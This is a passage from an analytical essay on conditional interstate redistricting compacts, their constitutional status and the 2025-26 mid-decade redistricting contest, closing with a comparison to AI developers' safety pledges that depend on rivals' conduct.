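Democrats would lose five seats in Illinois and gain four in Indiana and Wisconsin, which is close to an even trade. If Illinois paired with Indiana alone, they would lose five and gain two. LeRoy adds that Indiana and Wisconsin would bargain better together, since neither would face the much larger Illinois alone.

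Neutral districts rarely produce proportional results, though. A party whose voters are spread thinly can lose nearly every district without any gerrymander, and one whose voters cluster in cities wins a few districts by huge margins. Wisconsin's supreme court chose that state's current map in 2022, after the governor and legislature failed to agree, so a new commission might not move many seats there. If Democrats lost four seats in Illinois under neutral maps and gained only one in the other two states, Illinois Democrats would have good reason to refuse. Besides matching the number of seats, a compact meant to offset losses therefore has to compare the maps each state would otherwise use with the maps its commission would probably draw.

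The trio also doesn't meet one of LeRoy's own criteria for a promising partnership. LeRoy prefers states where citizens can put constitutional changes on the ballot, because redistricting reform is more popular with voters than with legislators, but Indiana and Wisconsin don't allow this. Illinois and Florida do, within limits, and LeRoy suggests them as another pair despite the distance between them.

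Krislov points out that competitive elections became rarer even though the maps drawn after the 2020 census gave neither party a national advantage. States whose gerrymanders offset each other could agree to standardise their redistricting procedures, the rules for the maps themselves, or both.

Krislov warns that this parity might not last, because another redistricting round or lawsuits in state courts could tilt the House map again. An agreement made while the parties are level would insure both against that. This is a good argument for a party that does not know who will win the next round, but it is weaker for one that expects to win.

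### The Mid-Atlantic bill

Democrats in the Maryland Senate chose a much larger group of partners in 2017. On 20 March a committee voted down Hogan's plan for an independent board and approved Senate Bill 1023, as Delmarva Public Media's *MD Lawmakers Reject Governor's Redistricting Plan* (2017) reported. Under the bill, Maryland would create a commission only if New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Virginia and North Carolina all adopted a similar process.

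The commission was fairly strong. The Maryland General Assembly's *Independent Congressional Redistricting Commission* (2017) gave it nine members. Leaders of the two main parties would appoint four each, and those eight would choose a chair who belonged to neither. Adopting a map took six votes, so one party's appointees and the chair could not do it on their own. The map would take effect without a vote in the legislature. The original bill had five members and let a bare majority decide, but senators strengthened the design in committee.

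Maryland's legislative staff, advised by the attorney general, would judge whether the other states' processes were "substantially similar". The five states could let their legislatures vote on a map but not change it. If they had not all acted by the end of 2020, Maryland would draw its next map in the usual way, and the offer would stay open until the end of 2032. The bill's timetable called for the maps after the 2030 census to be finished in November 2031, more than a year before the offer expired.

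The group of states was politically mixed, but Republicans would have given up more seats than Democrats. Republicans held 13 of Pennsylvania's 18 seats, according to WHYY's *Maryland to Pennsylvania (and four other states)*, and ten of North Carolina's 13. Voters in both states were divided fairly evenly, so Republicans would have lost about seven seats across the two states if results had been proportional. Maryland Democrats would have lost about two. New York and New Jersey could not make up the difference, because Democrats had not drawn the maps in either state. A federal court had drawn New York's, and New Jersey already used a commission.

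Democrats could reasonably call this fair, since Republicans had gained more from gerrymandering. But Republican legislators in Pennsylvania and North Carolina had little reason to accept it. All five states also had split-party control (WYPR, *Democrats tie redistricting reform to 5 other states*, 2017), so the necessary laws would probably have needed support from both parties in each state.

The bill passed the Senate by 30 votes to 16 and the House by 87 to 51. Hogan vetoed it on 8 May 2017 and called it "a smoke screen" (Gaines, 2017, *Hogan vetoes Democrats' solution to gerrymandering, vows further efforts at reform*). The co-chairs of a redistricting reform commission that Hogan had set up in 2015 defended the veto in the Baltimore Sun, arguing that the bill put off reform until five other states acted, "something no one expects to happen". They also cited a Goucher Poll from that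 February, in which the public backed their side by 73 to 19 per cent, with similar support among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

The poll is good evidence that Marylanders wanted reform, but weaker evidence that Democratic voters would have wanted it if it meant losing two seats in Congress with nothing in return. Hogan's position required no such sacrifice, because a neutral map in Maryland would have helped his party.

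The sponsors replied that gerrymandering was a national problem, that the federal government was failing to lead, and that a regional approach was better than acting alone. Richie and Plier had made a similar argument for Raskin's bill in a Washington Post article, excerpted in Election Law Blog's *Rob Richie and Austin Plier in WaPo*, which said that reform in Maryland alone would worsen a national tilt towards Republicans. FairVote projected that Democrats would need about 55 per cent of the vote to win the House in 2016.

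That reply justifies making an offer conditional, but it does not explain why the condition had to include five particular states, or why two of them should be states where Republicans had much more to lose.

The veto vote raised further doubts. In 2017 the bill had passed both chambers with majorities just large enough to override a veto, which in Maryland takes three-fifths of the members. Yet in January 2018 Craig Zucker, the lead sponsor, moved to postpone the vote until 9 April, the last day of the session. The Maryland General Assembly's *Independent Congressional Redistricting Commission* (2017) bill history records that the Senate sustained the veto that day by 45 votes to none, with no sponsor voting to override. It gives no reason, but the U.S. Supreme Court was considering a challenge to Maryland's Sixth District at the time, which may have encouraged senators to wait.

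### Telling a sincere offer from an evasive one

Legislators can vote for a conditional bill whether they want the joint reform or hope it never happens, so it is unclear from their votes which they want. It is similarly unclear whether an AI developer wants to slow down when it promises to do so once its rivals do.

The Illinois vote revealed little about its supporters' sincerity because the bill's condition was so unlikely to be met. A realistic condition makes a vote more informative by driving away some insincere supporters. Suppose half of a bill's potential supporters are sincere, and the condition scares off two-thirds of the insincere half. Three-quarters of the remaining supporters are then sincere.

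A compact's chance of taking effect depends heavily on which states must agree. Suppose each eligible state has a one-in-five chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that all five Mid-Atlantic partners agree is then about 1 in 3,000. Pinsky's bill needed only one state, and if eight were eligible, the chance that at least one would agree is 83 per cent. The real chance of finding one would be lower, because Republican legislatures would tend to refuse for the same reasons. Still, someone who wants a deal will usually prefer a condition that several partners could each satisfy.

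A sincere offer should also be one the other side might accept. Pinsky's limits on size and party control made a roughly even trade possible but did not guarantee it. The Potomac Compact began with a plausible trade too, but its list of substitutes for Virginia included states too small to match Maryland's losses, and its multi-member districts added a condition neither state controlled. Raskin had supported proportional voting for years, so these features look more like ambition or careless drafting than evasion.

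Hogan's defeated bill covered state legislative districts as well as congressional ones. As in Illinois, the fear of unilateral disarmament gave Democrats no reason to reject the part on state districts, which Maryland could have reformed without waiting for other states. They could have opposed Hogan's board and proposed another. But the sponsors of Senate Bill 1023 left state districts out of it.

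Effort after the vote is harder to fake. Someone who wants a conditional agreement to take effect has to find partners and change the terms when they refuse. Senate Bill 1023 required Maryland's secretary of state to send copies to legislative leaders in the five other states, which takes little effort. Reznik had sponsored House Bill 367, which the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Independent Congressional Redistricting Commission* (2017) describes as identical to the Senate bill. He did more after the veto, cutting the number of partners from five to one and bringing the smaller compact back in three successive years.

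On this evidence, Hogan's charge fits the Mid-Atlantic bill fairly well, though not everyone who voted for it. Pinsky, one of the bill's 26 sponsors, had already offered to give up Maryland's gerrymander if a single Republican state of similar size would do the same.

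## Whether a compact binds the states that sign it

The legislators who enact a compact may be out of office by the next census, so even a sincere promise is worth little unless it binds their successors. But the more firmly a compact binds the states, the more likely they are to need permission from Congress to make it.

### When Congress has to consent

Under the Constitution's Compact Clause, no state may "enter into any Agreement or Compact with another State" without the consent of Congress. The clause limits states somewhat like the way antitrust law limits companies, by making some agreements between rivals unlawful. Read literally, the clause would let Congress block a redistricting compact by taking no action on it, but the Supreme Court has used a looser test since the 1890s.

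The test comes from *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), in which Virginia asked the U.S. Supreme Court to void a boundary that the two states had agreed on in 1803, because Congress had not consented. Justice Field thought the clause could not cover every agreement. He wrote that it would be absurd to make states wait for Congress before uniting to keep out cholera. They needed consent only for a combination "tending to the increase of political power in the states" that might interfere with federal supremacy, and marking an existing boundary did not do that. The Court also found that Congress had consented by implication, since it had long used the line to lay out judicial, tax and election districts. The result therefore did not depend on Field's test, and the Court did not rest a decision on it until 1976.

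In *United States Steel Corp. v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), the Court considered a much more ambitious compact, which created a commission to audit companies operating across state lines. By 1972, 21 states had joined. Congress had passed none of the 12 bills introduced to approve it. Companies facing audits sued. The Court upheld the compact by seven votes to two, reasoning that the members gained no power they lacked on their own, could reject the commission's rules, and were each "free to withdraw at any time". Four states, including Illinois and Indiana, withdrew while the case was under way.

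*Northeast Bancorp v. Board of Governors, FRS* (1985) made the effect on other states an explicit part of the test. Massachusetts and Connecticut had passed laws letting banking companies from elsewhere in New England buy their banks if the buyer's home state allowed the same in return. Opponents called this an unapproved compact to keep out the rest of the country. The Court had "some doubt" that it was a compact, because the states had set up no joint body, either could repeal its law alone, and neither law required other states to exclude outsiders too. Even if it was a compact, the Court held, it did not give the New England states more political power at the expense of other states, and a federal banking statute already allowed such laws.

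### Why a redistricting compact probably passes

LeRoy argues that a redistricting compact meets both parts of the test. It may change whom a state elects to the House, but not how many members the state elects, so the state gains no power relative to the federal government. Congress could still override the compact's rules under the Elections Clause. States outside the compact would keep all their seats and continue to draw their own maps. LeRoy contrasts this with the National Popular Vote compact, which he considers probably unconstitutional. Once its members held a majority of presidential electors, no other state could decide an election.

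The Court's test concerns the power of states, not parties. A lopsided compact might hand control of the House to one party, which would matter a great deal to a non-member state run by the other. But any state can already shift the House's balance by redrawing its own map, without anyone's permission.

LeRoy also thinks some agreements could fall outside the clause entirely. Each state could create its own commission, with the other states' laws determining only when it starts work. After that, each state would follow its own law, much as Massachusetts and Connecticut did. LeRoy relies rather heavily on the bank case here, treating the Court's doubt that the two laws were a compact as a holding that they were not.

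The Illinois bill would probably not qualify for this exemption, although it had no joint body. Its release clause made each state's duties depend on whether the others kept performing theirs. The Congressional Research Service (2022) lists such conditions among the four usual signs of a compact. Drafters could avoid that label by removing the clause, but the bill would then lose its main deterrent to cheating.

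### If the Court read the clause more strictly

The greater risk is that the Court will change the test. The Compact Clause covers "any" agreement, and Crocker complains in *A Prophylactic Approach to Compact Constitutionality* (2023) that the Court has "essentially read the Compact Clause out of existence". On this view, almost everything the clause still forbids would be unlawful even without it.

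Justice White had made a similar argument in his dissent in the tax case. He reasoned that if the clause has any meaning of its own, it must stop states from doing together some things that each may do alone. He thought such a complex and detailed scheme needed Congress's consent because of its potential effect on federal power, and he pointed out that the tax commission had boasted of "bottling up" a federal bill. By that standard, the Illinois compact would clearly have needed consent too, since it would have set the rules for at least 411 of the 435 House seats.

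LeRoy replies that states had no power over congressional districts before the Constitution created Congress, so they give up none of their original sovereignty by sharing that power. LeRoy also argues that the Elections Clause leaves state redistricting rules in force until Congress overrides them, so silence already amounts to consent. This second reply is less convincing, because Congress had spent decades acting as though the line was valid in the boundary case, whereas it would have done nothing about a new redistricting compact. Crocker wants Congress to set up a system in which states submit their compacts and its silence then counts as consent, which would give a stronger legal basis for inferring consent.

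Neither reply protects a compact that covers state legislative districts. States drew those before the Constitution existed, and the Elections Clause does not apply to them. Raoul therefore made the Illinois bill easier to challenge by adding state districts to it.

So far the danger is mostly theoretical. According to LeRoy, no federal court has struck down a compact for lack of consent. A Missouri trial court did so in 2015, in a one-page decision, but an appeals court later dismissed the case as moot. The popular-vote compact could bring the question back. National Popular Vote, which promotes the compact, expects opponents to sue once enough states have joined. *Shapiro Signals Support for Compact That Could Sideline Electoral College* (Stauffer, 2026) reports that Pennsylvania's governor has spoken in its favour. The Court could reject that compact for reasons specific to presidential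 elections. If it instead held that every agreement needs consent, redistricting compacts would need it too.

### Leaving a compact

New York and New Jersey created the Waterfront Commission in 1953 to fight corruption at their shared port. Congress approved the compact, which did not mention withdrawal. At the time, about 70 per cent of the port's waterfront employees worked on the New York side. By 2018, more than 80 per cent of the hours were worked on the New Jersey side, according to New Jersey, whose legislature voted to leave the compact. New York objected.

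In *New York v. New Jersey* (2023), the Court unanimously held that New Jersey could withdraw from its compact with New York. It treated the compact as a contract and applied the ordinary rule that either party may end an agreement that calls for continuing performance with no end date. The justices added that states do not lightly give up sovereign powers such as policing. The Port Authority, which LeRoy describes as the subject of the dispute, is a different agency with its own compact, which the opinion mentions only in a footnote.

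The ruling does not apply to compacts that set boundaries, divide water or transfer property. A redistricting compact does none of these things. Its members agree to follow a procedure every ten years, indefinitely, so if the text did not mention withdrawal, any member could probably leave at any time. The Illinois bill expressly allowed withdrawal, and LeRoy reads the Potomac Compact as also allowing members to leave.

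A state can still delay a partner's withdrawal by suing. The commission sued the day after New Jersey enacted its withdrawal law and won in the trial court, but an appeals court ruled that the state was immune from the commission's suit. New York then went directly to the Supreme Court, which ordered New Jersey to stay in the compact while the case was pending. More than five years passed between the withdrawal law and the final ruling. At that pace, a redistricting dispute could outlast two congressional elections, so a temporary order keeping the state in the compact would matter more than the final judgment.

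Sponsors could include a ban on withdrawal in the compact. The Court confirmed that states may do this, and some have. The Snake River Compact of 1950 ends only if both legislatures and Congress agree, and the Delaware River Basin Compact of 1961 allows no member to end it alone for 100 years. But Congress approved both agreements. It did not approve the tax compact, which the Court upheld partly because states were free to leave.

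If the sponsors of a redistricting compact let members leave freely, they probably don't need Congress's consent, but a new majority in a member state can repeal the compact just before mapmaking begins. If they forbid withdrawal, they may need the consent of Congress, which has repeatedly failed to act on gerrymandering. The Supreme Court did not hold in 1978 that a compact without congressional consent must let members leave, so a ban on withdrawal might survive, but opponents would attack it first. Even the Illinois bill's modest rule, which delayed withdrawals made shortly before an election, might have drawn a challenge.

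If the states could get Congress to consent to their compact, a state legislature could not override it with an ordinary statute. The Law Library of Congress explains that an approved compact becomes federal law if Congress could legislate on its subject, and Congress plainly can legislate on congressional districts.

### Joining by constitutional amendment

To avoid this dilemma, LeRoy proposes that each state join by amending its own constitution. The compact would leave every member free to withdraw, as the tax compact did. But a state that wanted to leave would have to amend its constitution again, which requires voters' approval in nearly every state. LeRoy argues that this restraint should not trigger the need for consent, because it comes from the state's own constitution and not from a promise to its partners. The method dates back to at least 1792, when Kentucky included a compact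 in its constitution.

This would also have answered Righter's objection to the Illinois bill. If a state joins by adopting the amendment, it cannot promise something it lacks the power to deliver.

An amendment mainly protects the compact from a new legislative majority, which would have the strongest motive to leave. Voters can still change their minds, especially if they believe the other side has cheated. State courts can also weaken an amendment by interpreting it narrowly, and a party may take control of the commission without repealing anything. LeRoy notes that partisans have taken over some supposedly independent commissions.

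An amendment that is hard to repeal is also hard to pass, and in states without citizens' initiatives, such as Texas, legislators would have to propose it. This raises *c*, the burden of enacting the agreement in the earlier calculation, so a state would need more confidence that its partner will join.

States in a compact also need similar barriers to leaving it. Suppose Illinois joined by constitutional amendment and Indiana by ordinary statute. Illinois's firmer commitment would make it easier to exploit, because Indiana could leave in a single legislative session while Illinois might need a statewide vote before it could respond.

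### What holds a state to its promise

A state compact is binding partly because it is enacted law, which an AI developer's published safety policy is not. While the compact is in force, a legislature that ignores the commission's map is breaking its own state's law, and residents could ask a state court to stop it. But if the compact is only a statute, the legislature can repeal it and then draw whatever map it likes.

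Repeal may do a party little political harm if Reznik was right that gerrymandering does not lose elections, and the party could present its withdrawal as self-defence. An amendment makes withdrawal harder because the party would have to make that case to the voters and win.

The remaining restraint is retaliation, and its strength depends on speed. Take the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma and apply them to each House election: 3 for mutual restraint, 5 for cheating alone and 2 when both sides cheat. A map normally serves for five elections. If one state gerrymanders at the start of the decade, its total depends on how soon its partner does the same:

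| What happens | Cheating state's total over five elections |
|---|---|
| Neither state cheats | 15 |
| Partner responds before the first election | 10 |
| Partner responds after one election | 13 |
| Partner responds after two elections | 16 |

With these payoffs, a response after one election still makes cheating a mistake. A response after two elections comes too late, unless the cheating state also fears losing cooperation in the next decade.

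Federal law has never barred legislatures from redrawing districts between censuses, as I-CONnect's *U.S. Federal and State Constitutional Limits on Mid-Decade Redistricting* explains, so it does not prevent a quick response. Some states' own laws do, and the Congressional Research Service's *Mid-Decade Congressional Redistricting* gives the example of New York, which forbids redrawing its congressional map mid-decade unless a court orders a change. A state with such a rule could be released from the compact and still be unable to retaliate. To make its threat to retaliate credible, the state would have to put the release clause in the constitutional amendment and let the legislature redraw the map as soon as a partner broke the agreement, without another statewide vote.

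## The redistricting contest of 2025 and 2026, fought without a compact

Nine states went into the November 2026 elections with different congressional maps than in 2024. Federal law had always allowed this, but custom had mostly limited redrawing to once a decade, after the census. No compact bound these states, so only custom, threats and the prospect of retaliation could hold them back.

### How the custom gave way

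The custom of redrawing maps only once a decade dates from the twentieth century. *Gerrymandering whiplash* (Raderstorf, Johnson and Penrose, 2026), a study for the advocacy group Protect Democracy, notes that Ohio redrew its map seven times between 1878 and 1892. In the 50 years before 2025, only Texas (in 2003) and Georgia (in 2005) chose to redraw mid-decade. Illinois's 2016 compact would have made the custom a rule for its members' commissions.

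In July 2025 President Trump urged Texas Republicans to redraw their state's map. They aimed to gain five House seats, and Governor Greg Abbott signed the new map on 29 August, according to International IDEA's *Gerrymandering deepens across the United States* (2025). California's Democrats replied with a map meant to gain their party five seats. A commission draws California's districts, so the legislature needed voters to amend the state constitution, which they did that November by approving Proposition 50.

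Republicans in Missouri and North Carolina then redrew their maps to gain one seat each, and Florida Republicans sought four. Ohio and Utah had less choice. *Why Republican redistricting flopped* (Cameron, 2026) explains that Ohio's constitution required a new map, and that a successful lawsuit in Utah led to a Democratic-leaning district in Salt Lake City.

In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Louisiana v. Callais* that Louisiana's map, which had two majority-Black districts, was a racial gerrymander. The ruling weakened the Voting Rights Act's protection for districts with large minority populations, which gave Republicans in the South another opportunity to redraw maps in their favor. Alabama, Louisiana and Tennessee soon drew new maps, each aimed at one Democratic seat. Raderstorf and colleagues think the decision came too late for most states to use before November, so more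 may do so before 2028.

Courts blocked new maps in two states. Virginia's supreme court struck down a constitutional amendment that would have let Democrats use a new map. Missouri used its new map in the August primary, but the state's supreme court barred officials from using it again unless voters approved it in a referendum. Federal judges then ruled that switching maps after a primary was unconstitutional. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the state court less than six weeks before the election, and Missouri went back to its 2024 map.

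Legislators stopped other attempts to redraw maps. Indiana's Senate voted down a new map in December 2025. *Election Shows that Democrats Destroyed Trump's Gerrymandering Scheme* (Bisognano, 2026) lists five more states where Republicans abandoned the idea: Georgia, Kansas, Nebraska, New Hampshire and South Carolina. Bisognano runs the Democratic Party's redistricting committee and credits public opposition, which the committee's affiliate had helped organise.

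Published counts of the redrawn states differ mainly because Missouri adopted a new map but did not use it in November. *Redistricting Tracker* (Linderman, 2026) counts ten states that adopted new maps, evidently including Missouri. The Associated Press article *9 states have new US House districts for the midterm elections* (ABC News, 2026) counts only the nine that used them in November. Bisognano's count of eight includes Missouri but covers only Republican-led states. Ballotpedia (2026) counted six in January, before Florida and the three states that acted after *Callais* adopted their maps. Of the nine states that used new maps, seven redrew by choice, all except Ohio and Utah.

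These maps moved 34.8 million people, about one American in ten, into a different district. Raderstorf and colleagues calculated this by comparing the old and new districts block by block, using the 2020 census. Texas moved 10.4 million people and California 9.2 million. Utah moved 69 per cent of its population and North Carolina 5 per cent.

People who stay in the same numbered district can still find that most of its other voters are new, so the study also counted districts where more than a quarter of the electorate was new. These districts hold 18.5 per cent of the country's voters, many of whom have lost a representative whose record they knew. Mutual restraint could spare voters this disruption, which would be a benefit even if the parties' gains cancel out.

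### What the new maps won

The Democrats won the House easily. By 2 December they had at least 259 of the 435 seats, with a recount in Minnesota and two runoffs in Louisiana still to come (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026). At 258 seats, their majority was already the party's largest since 1992, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026).

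Outside Missouri, Republicans had redrawn 15 Democratic seats to try to win them. Two days after the election, Oppenheim (2026) reported in *Who won the redistricting war?* that Republicans had won two of these seats, one near Dallas and one in Memphis, and Democrats had kept 11. The other two were still undecided some days later, with a Democrat narrowly ahead in Florida's Ninth District and the last seat depending on one of the Louisiana runoffs. Democrats won all six seats that the new maps in California and Utah had tilted towards them.

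A tally of targeted seats can't show what would have happened under the old maps. This one looks like a heavy defeat for the Republican mapmakers. Before the election, the Associated Press had estimated that they could gain up to nine seats overall, the 15 they targeted minus the Democrats' six. But in such a good year for Democrats, many Republicans would have lost under the old maps too.

Trende (2026) tried to estimate this in *Did Re-Redistricting Actually Hurt Republicans?*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute. Trende compared each district's 2026 House result with its 2024 presidential result, found the median swing in each state, and applied it to the state's old districts. In North Carolina, the median swing was about 17.4 points towards the Democrats.

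| State | Result under the new map | Trende's estimate for the old map |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | Democrats 10, Republicans 4 | The same |
| Texas | Republicans gained one targeted seat but lost two others | Republicans lose the same two and gain none |
| California | Democrats gained about five seats | Republicans fall from nine seats to five, or perhaps four |
| Utah | Democrats gained one seat | Republicans could have lost three |

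By these figures, Proposition 50 gained Democrats about one seat, and the map a Utah judge imposed may have saved Republicans two. Trende calls the method imperfect. Candidates might have faced different opponents in their old districts, and *Callais* may have brought more Black voters to the polls in some states.

Two other analyses broadly agree. Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, estimated that Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps, with gains in Texas and Florida. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn’t Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026), found that only North Carolina's map seemed to have backfired, and "only barely". The new maps therefore probably helped Republicans, but much less than they had hoped and not nearly enough to keep the House.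 They could matter more in a closer election in 2028 or 2030.

### Laws that allow a redraw if other states redraw

California's legislators first made their response to Texas conditional. The 18 August draft of the California Legislature's *Assembly Constitutional Amendment No. 8* (2025) would have put the new districts into use only if "Texas, Florida, or another state" put its own new map into effect between August 2025 and the end of 2030. Maps ordered by a federal court would not have triggered the change. Ohio had to redraw anyway, so its map would have counted only if the state adopted it by one particular procedure.

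On 21 August, the day after the Texas House passed its map, the legislators deleted the condition and wrote instead that California was acting in response to Texas. Governor Gavin Newsom's office told KTLA (2025) that the condition was "no longer applicable" and that removing it would give voters a simpler description of the measure. But the Texas Senate had not yet voted, and Abbott did not sign the map until 29 August. IVN's *CA Dems Remove Trigger Language from Redistricting Bill* therefore describes the amended measure as pre-emptive.

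The deletion probably made no difference to the result, since Missouri's new map in September would have met the condition even if Texas had backed down. The original wording was a poor deterrent because any state could meet the condition, so Texas could not be sure of avoiding California's map by holding back. The draft also did not provide for withdrawing California's map if Texas later repealed its own.

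Virginia's amendment kept the condition that another state act first. Virginians had given congressional redistricting to a 16-member commission in 2020. The amendment, which they voted on in April 2026, would have let the legislature redraw the map if any other state had redrawn its own mid-decade without a court order. Several already had, so the condition was met before the vote. In its official explanation, the Virginia Department of Elections (2026) told voters that a "yes" would allow a redraw "since other states have done so". Straight Arrow News' *Virginia voters to decide if Democrats can redraw congressional map* points out that the clause did not specify which party had to control the other state, so Virginia's Democrats could have cited California's map as their reason to act.

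Such a law resembles a compact's release clause, except that nobody has promised anything in return. It might still deter a rival if it passed before the rival acted. California's first draft appeared two days before the Texas House voted, and Virginia's amendment came months later, so both served mainly to justify retaliation to voters.

### Illinois waits for Indiana

Illinois Democrats made a similar threat without writing it into law. In late October 2025, Indiana's Republican governor, Mike Braun, called a special session to redraw the state's map. According to WGLT's *Remap retreat?*, leading Illinois Democrats had said that this would prompt them to act, but they ended their autumn session without a vote. Indiana's Senate then rejected its map, and Illinois kept the one it had.

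There is little evidence that the threat worked. Republicans hoped to gain two seats in Indiana, while Democrats already held 14 of Illinois's 17 and could expect only one more. If both states had redrawn their maps, Republicans would still have had a net gain of one seat. A threat of that size should not deter a party that cares only about its total number of seats. Indiana's map was also in doubt for other reasons. Axios' *What's next for Illinois redistricting before the 2026 elections* reported that it was unclear whether Indiana Republicans had the votes, and Bisognano credits public opposition for the outcome.

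It is no clearer that Indiana's restraint caused Illinois's. Texas, Missouri and North Carolina had all redrawn their maps by then, and Illinois had not redrawn its own in response. Its Democrats had their own reasons to hold back. State Senator Willie Preston, who chairs the Senate's Black caucus, objected that a 15th Democratic seat would stretch majority-Black Chicago districts far downstate and dilute their Black populations. Candidates had also begun filing for the March primary, so a new map would have required reopening the filing process. That problem grew each week Illinois waited, making the threat to redraw less believable by the time Indiana's senators voted.

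Illinois's leaders may have been ready to redraw their map if Indiana redrew its own, or they may never have wanted to and found Indiana's decision not to redraw a convenient excuse. Illinois would have kept its map either way, so only a new map in Indiana would have tested the threat. Neither state gave anything up, since both kept the lopsided maps they already had.

### A treaty to set commissions aside

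The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, proposed that Democratic states retaliate together. It had long supported redistricting commissions (WHCP, 2025) but changed its position in August 2025. Its argument in *Trump Ordered Texas To Gerrymander 5 New Republican-Leaning Congressional Districts* (2025) starts from the fact that commissions restrained Democrats much more than Republicans. Of the eleven states where commissions drew congressional maps, the eight with Democratic governors held 132 House seats and the three with Republican governors held 15.

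The Center for American Progress also published a model text for those states to enact, the *Redistricting Treaty*. It calls for every state with the power to redraw mid-decade to do so as early as the law allows. A state that enacts it also commits to bypassing its commission after the 2030 census until Congress sets national standards, at which point the commission returns. Those standards would have to include a numerical test requiring each party's share of a state's districts to match its share of the vote as closely as possible.

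The document is in effect a joint threat addressed to Congress, and not much of a treaty despite its name. It takes effect in each state as soon as that state approves it, with no minimum number of members. The signatories promise each other nothing, and no state is released if another breaks its word.

The threat sensibly aims to give Republicans a reason to support a federal ban. They had little reason to while commissions restrained Democratic states, but they may come to prefer a ban if those states gerrymander as hard as they can. But the treaty offers nothing to a Republican state that wants to stop gerrymandering. If Texas created a commission, it would still face gerrymandered maps in California until Congress passed a law. Under Pinsky's Maryland bill, a Republican state could have secured a fair map in Maryland by adopting a nonpartisan process itself. Democratic legislators might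 also come to like drawing the maps and lose interest in the ban.

Common Cause, which had campaigned for commissions for years, made a similar but smaller shift. It first urged Democratic states not to retaliate, according to States Newsroom. On 12 August 2025 it announced that it would judge countermeasures against six criteria and "not automatically condemn" them.

### What custom, threats and retaliation achieved

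The custom against redrawing districts mid-decade survived Texas's redraw in 2003 and Georgia's in 2005, after which no other state retaliated in kind. It broke down when President Trump pressed many states to break it at once. States faced no penalty for breaking the custom, while some Republican state legislators were punished for keeping to it. According to The New Republic's *Gerrymandering Is Only Going to Get Worse*, Trump backed successful primary challengers to some of those who had stood in his way. Republicans in at least six states still declined to redraw, so the reluctance that sustained the custom had not disappeared.

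California's threat was public and proved sincere, but Texas still went ahead. Republicans probably did so in part because they could redraw more states and expected to gain more than Democrats if redistricting spread. The commissions that Democrats had supported made the Democratic response slow and uncertain, as in Virginia.

California retaliated with Proposition 50 about as fast as it could. Its new map was in place before the first election under the Texas one, and it targeted the same number of seats. Between two states facing a decade of elections, that should be enough to make cheating a mistake. It did not stop Missouri, North Carolina or Florida from redrawing their maps. Part of the explanation may be that California's retaliation takes seats from California Republicans, while the Texas legislators who drew the first map keep theirs.

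Politicians who were hurt by the redistricting had more reason to want it to end. Kevin Kiley, a California congressman whose district Proposition 50 redrew, introduced a federal bill to ban mid-decade redistricting and cancel every map adopted since the 2024 election, according to his office's *Rep. Kiley Calls on House Leadership to Vote on Redistricting Bill*. He was then a Republican and his party controlled the House, but the bill did not become law. He lost in 2026.

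Raderstorf and colleagues expect the contest to continue because a gerrymander weakens as voters move or change their minds, and neither party wants to be the one that stops. They add that mapmakers who plan only a few months ahead can accept thinner margins than those who plan for ten years. The 2026 results show the risk of thin margins, as Republicans lost districts that Trump had carried by more than ten points.

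### Plans for 2028 and proposals to stop

In November 2026 Maryland voters passed an amendment that could let Democrats redraw the state's congressional map before 2028, according to *Four States May Redraw Their Congressional Maps After Midterm Blue Tsunami* (Stanton, 2026). The likely target is the First District, the only one of Maryland's eight that a Republican holds. A bill to redraw it failed earlier in the year when Bill Ferguson, the Democratic president of the state Senate, declined to pursue it. Maryland Democrats, who in 2017 asked five other states to reform redistricting alongside them, may now try to win all eight seats.

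New York's legislature has passed an amendment to allow mid-decade redistricting, but voters must still approve it. Wisconsin's governor-elect, the Democrat David Crowley, has said he would sign a new map, and Mississippi's Republican governor wants to redraw the state's only Democratic district. National Journal's *A détente in the redistricting wars?* (2026) reported in November that Democrats were waiting to decide whether to continue redistricting.

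Nobody appears to have proposed a new compact for mutual restraint since the contest began, so LeRoy's 2024 proposal seems to be the most recent. Those trying to end the contest have turned to Congress instead. In September 2025 Democrats introduced a bill to ban mid-decade maps and require commissions in every state, but Democracy Docket's *Amid GOP’s National Gerrymander, Democrats Push to Require Fair Maps* found no Republican cosponsors, even among those who had introduced similar bills before. In June 2026 former Vice President Mike Pence suggested a law tying new maps to the census, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pence Says Constitution Can Help Congress End Redistricting War* (2026). Two weeks later the Problem Solvers Caucus, a bipartisan House group, published a framework for national standards, as Griffiths reported in *The Gerrymandering Arms Race Is Breaking Democracy*.

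A federal law would bind every state at once, so no state would have to find a partner or worry that others would benefit from its restraint without restraining themselves. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Trump could veto a bill, and by then Democrats in Maryland and New York may have their own maps to protect.

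## AI safety pledges that depend on what rivals do

AI developers have no compact either, but several have safety policies that depend partly on what their rivals do. These policies are voluntary documents in which a company sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and how the company will respond. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

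An AI company's safety pledge can include a clause that tightens its commitments when rivals are careful, or one that loosens them when rivals are careless. As with a redistricting compact, the clause's effect depends largely on what triggers it, who decides whether the trigger has been met, and whether anyone can enforce it.

### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

Anthropic's first pledge did not depend on what its rivals did. GovAI explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

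Version 3.0 ended that commitment on 24 February 2026. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

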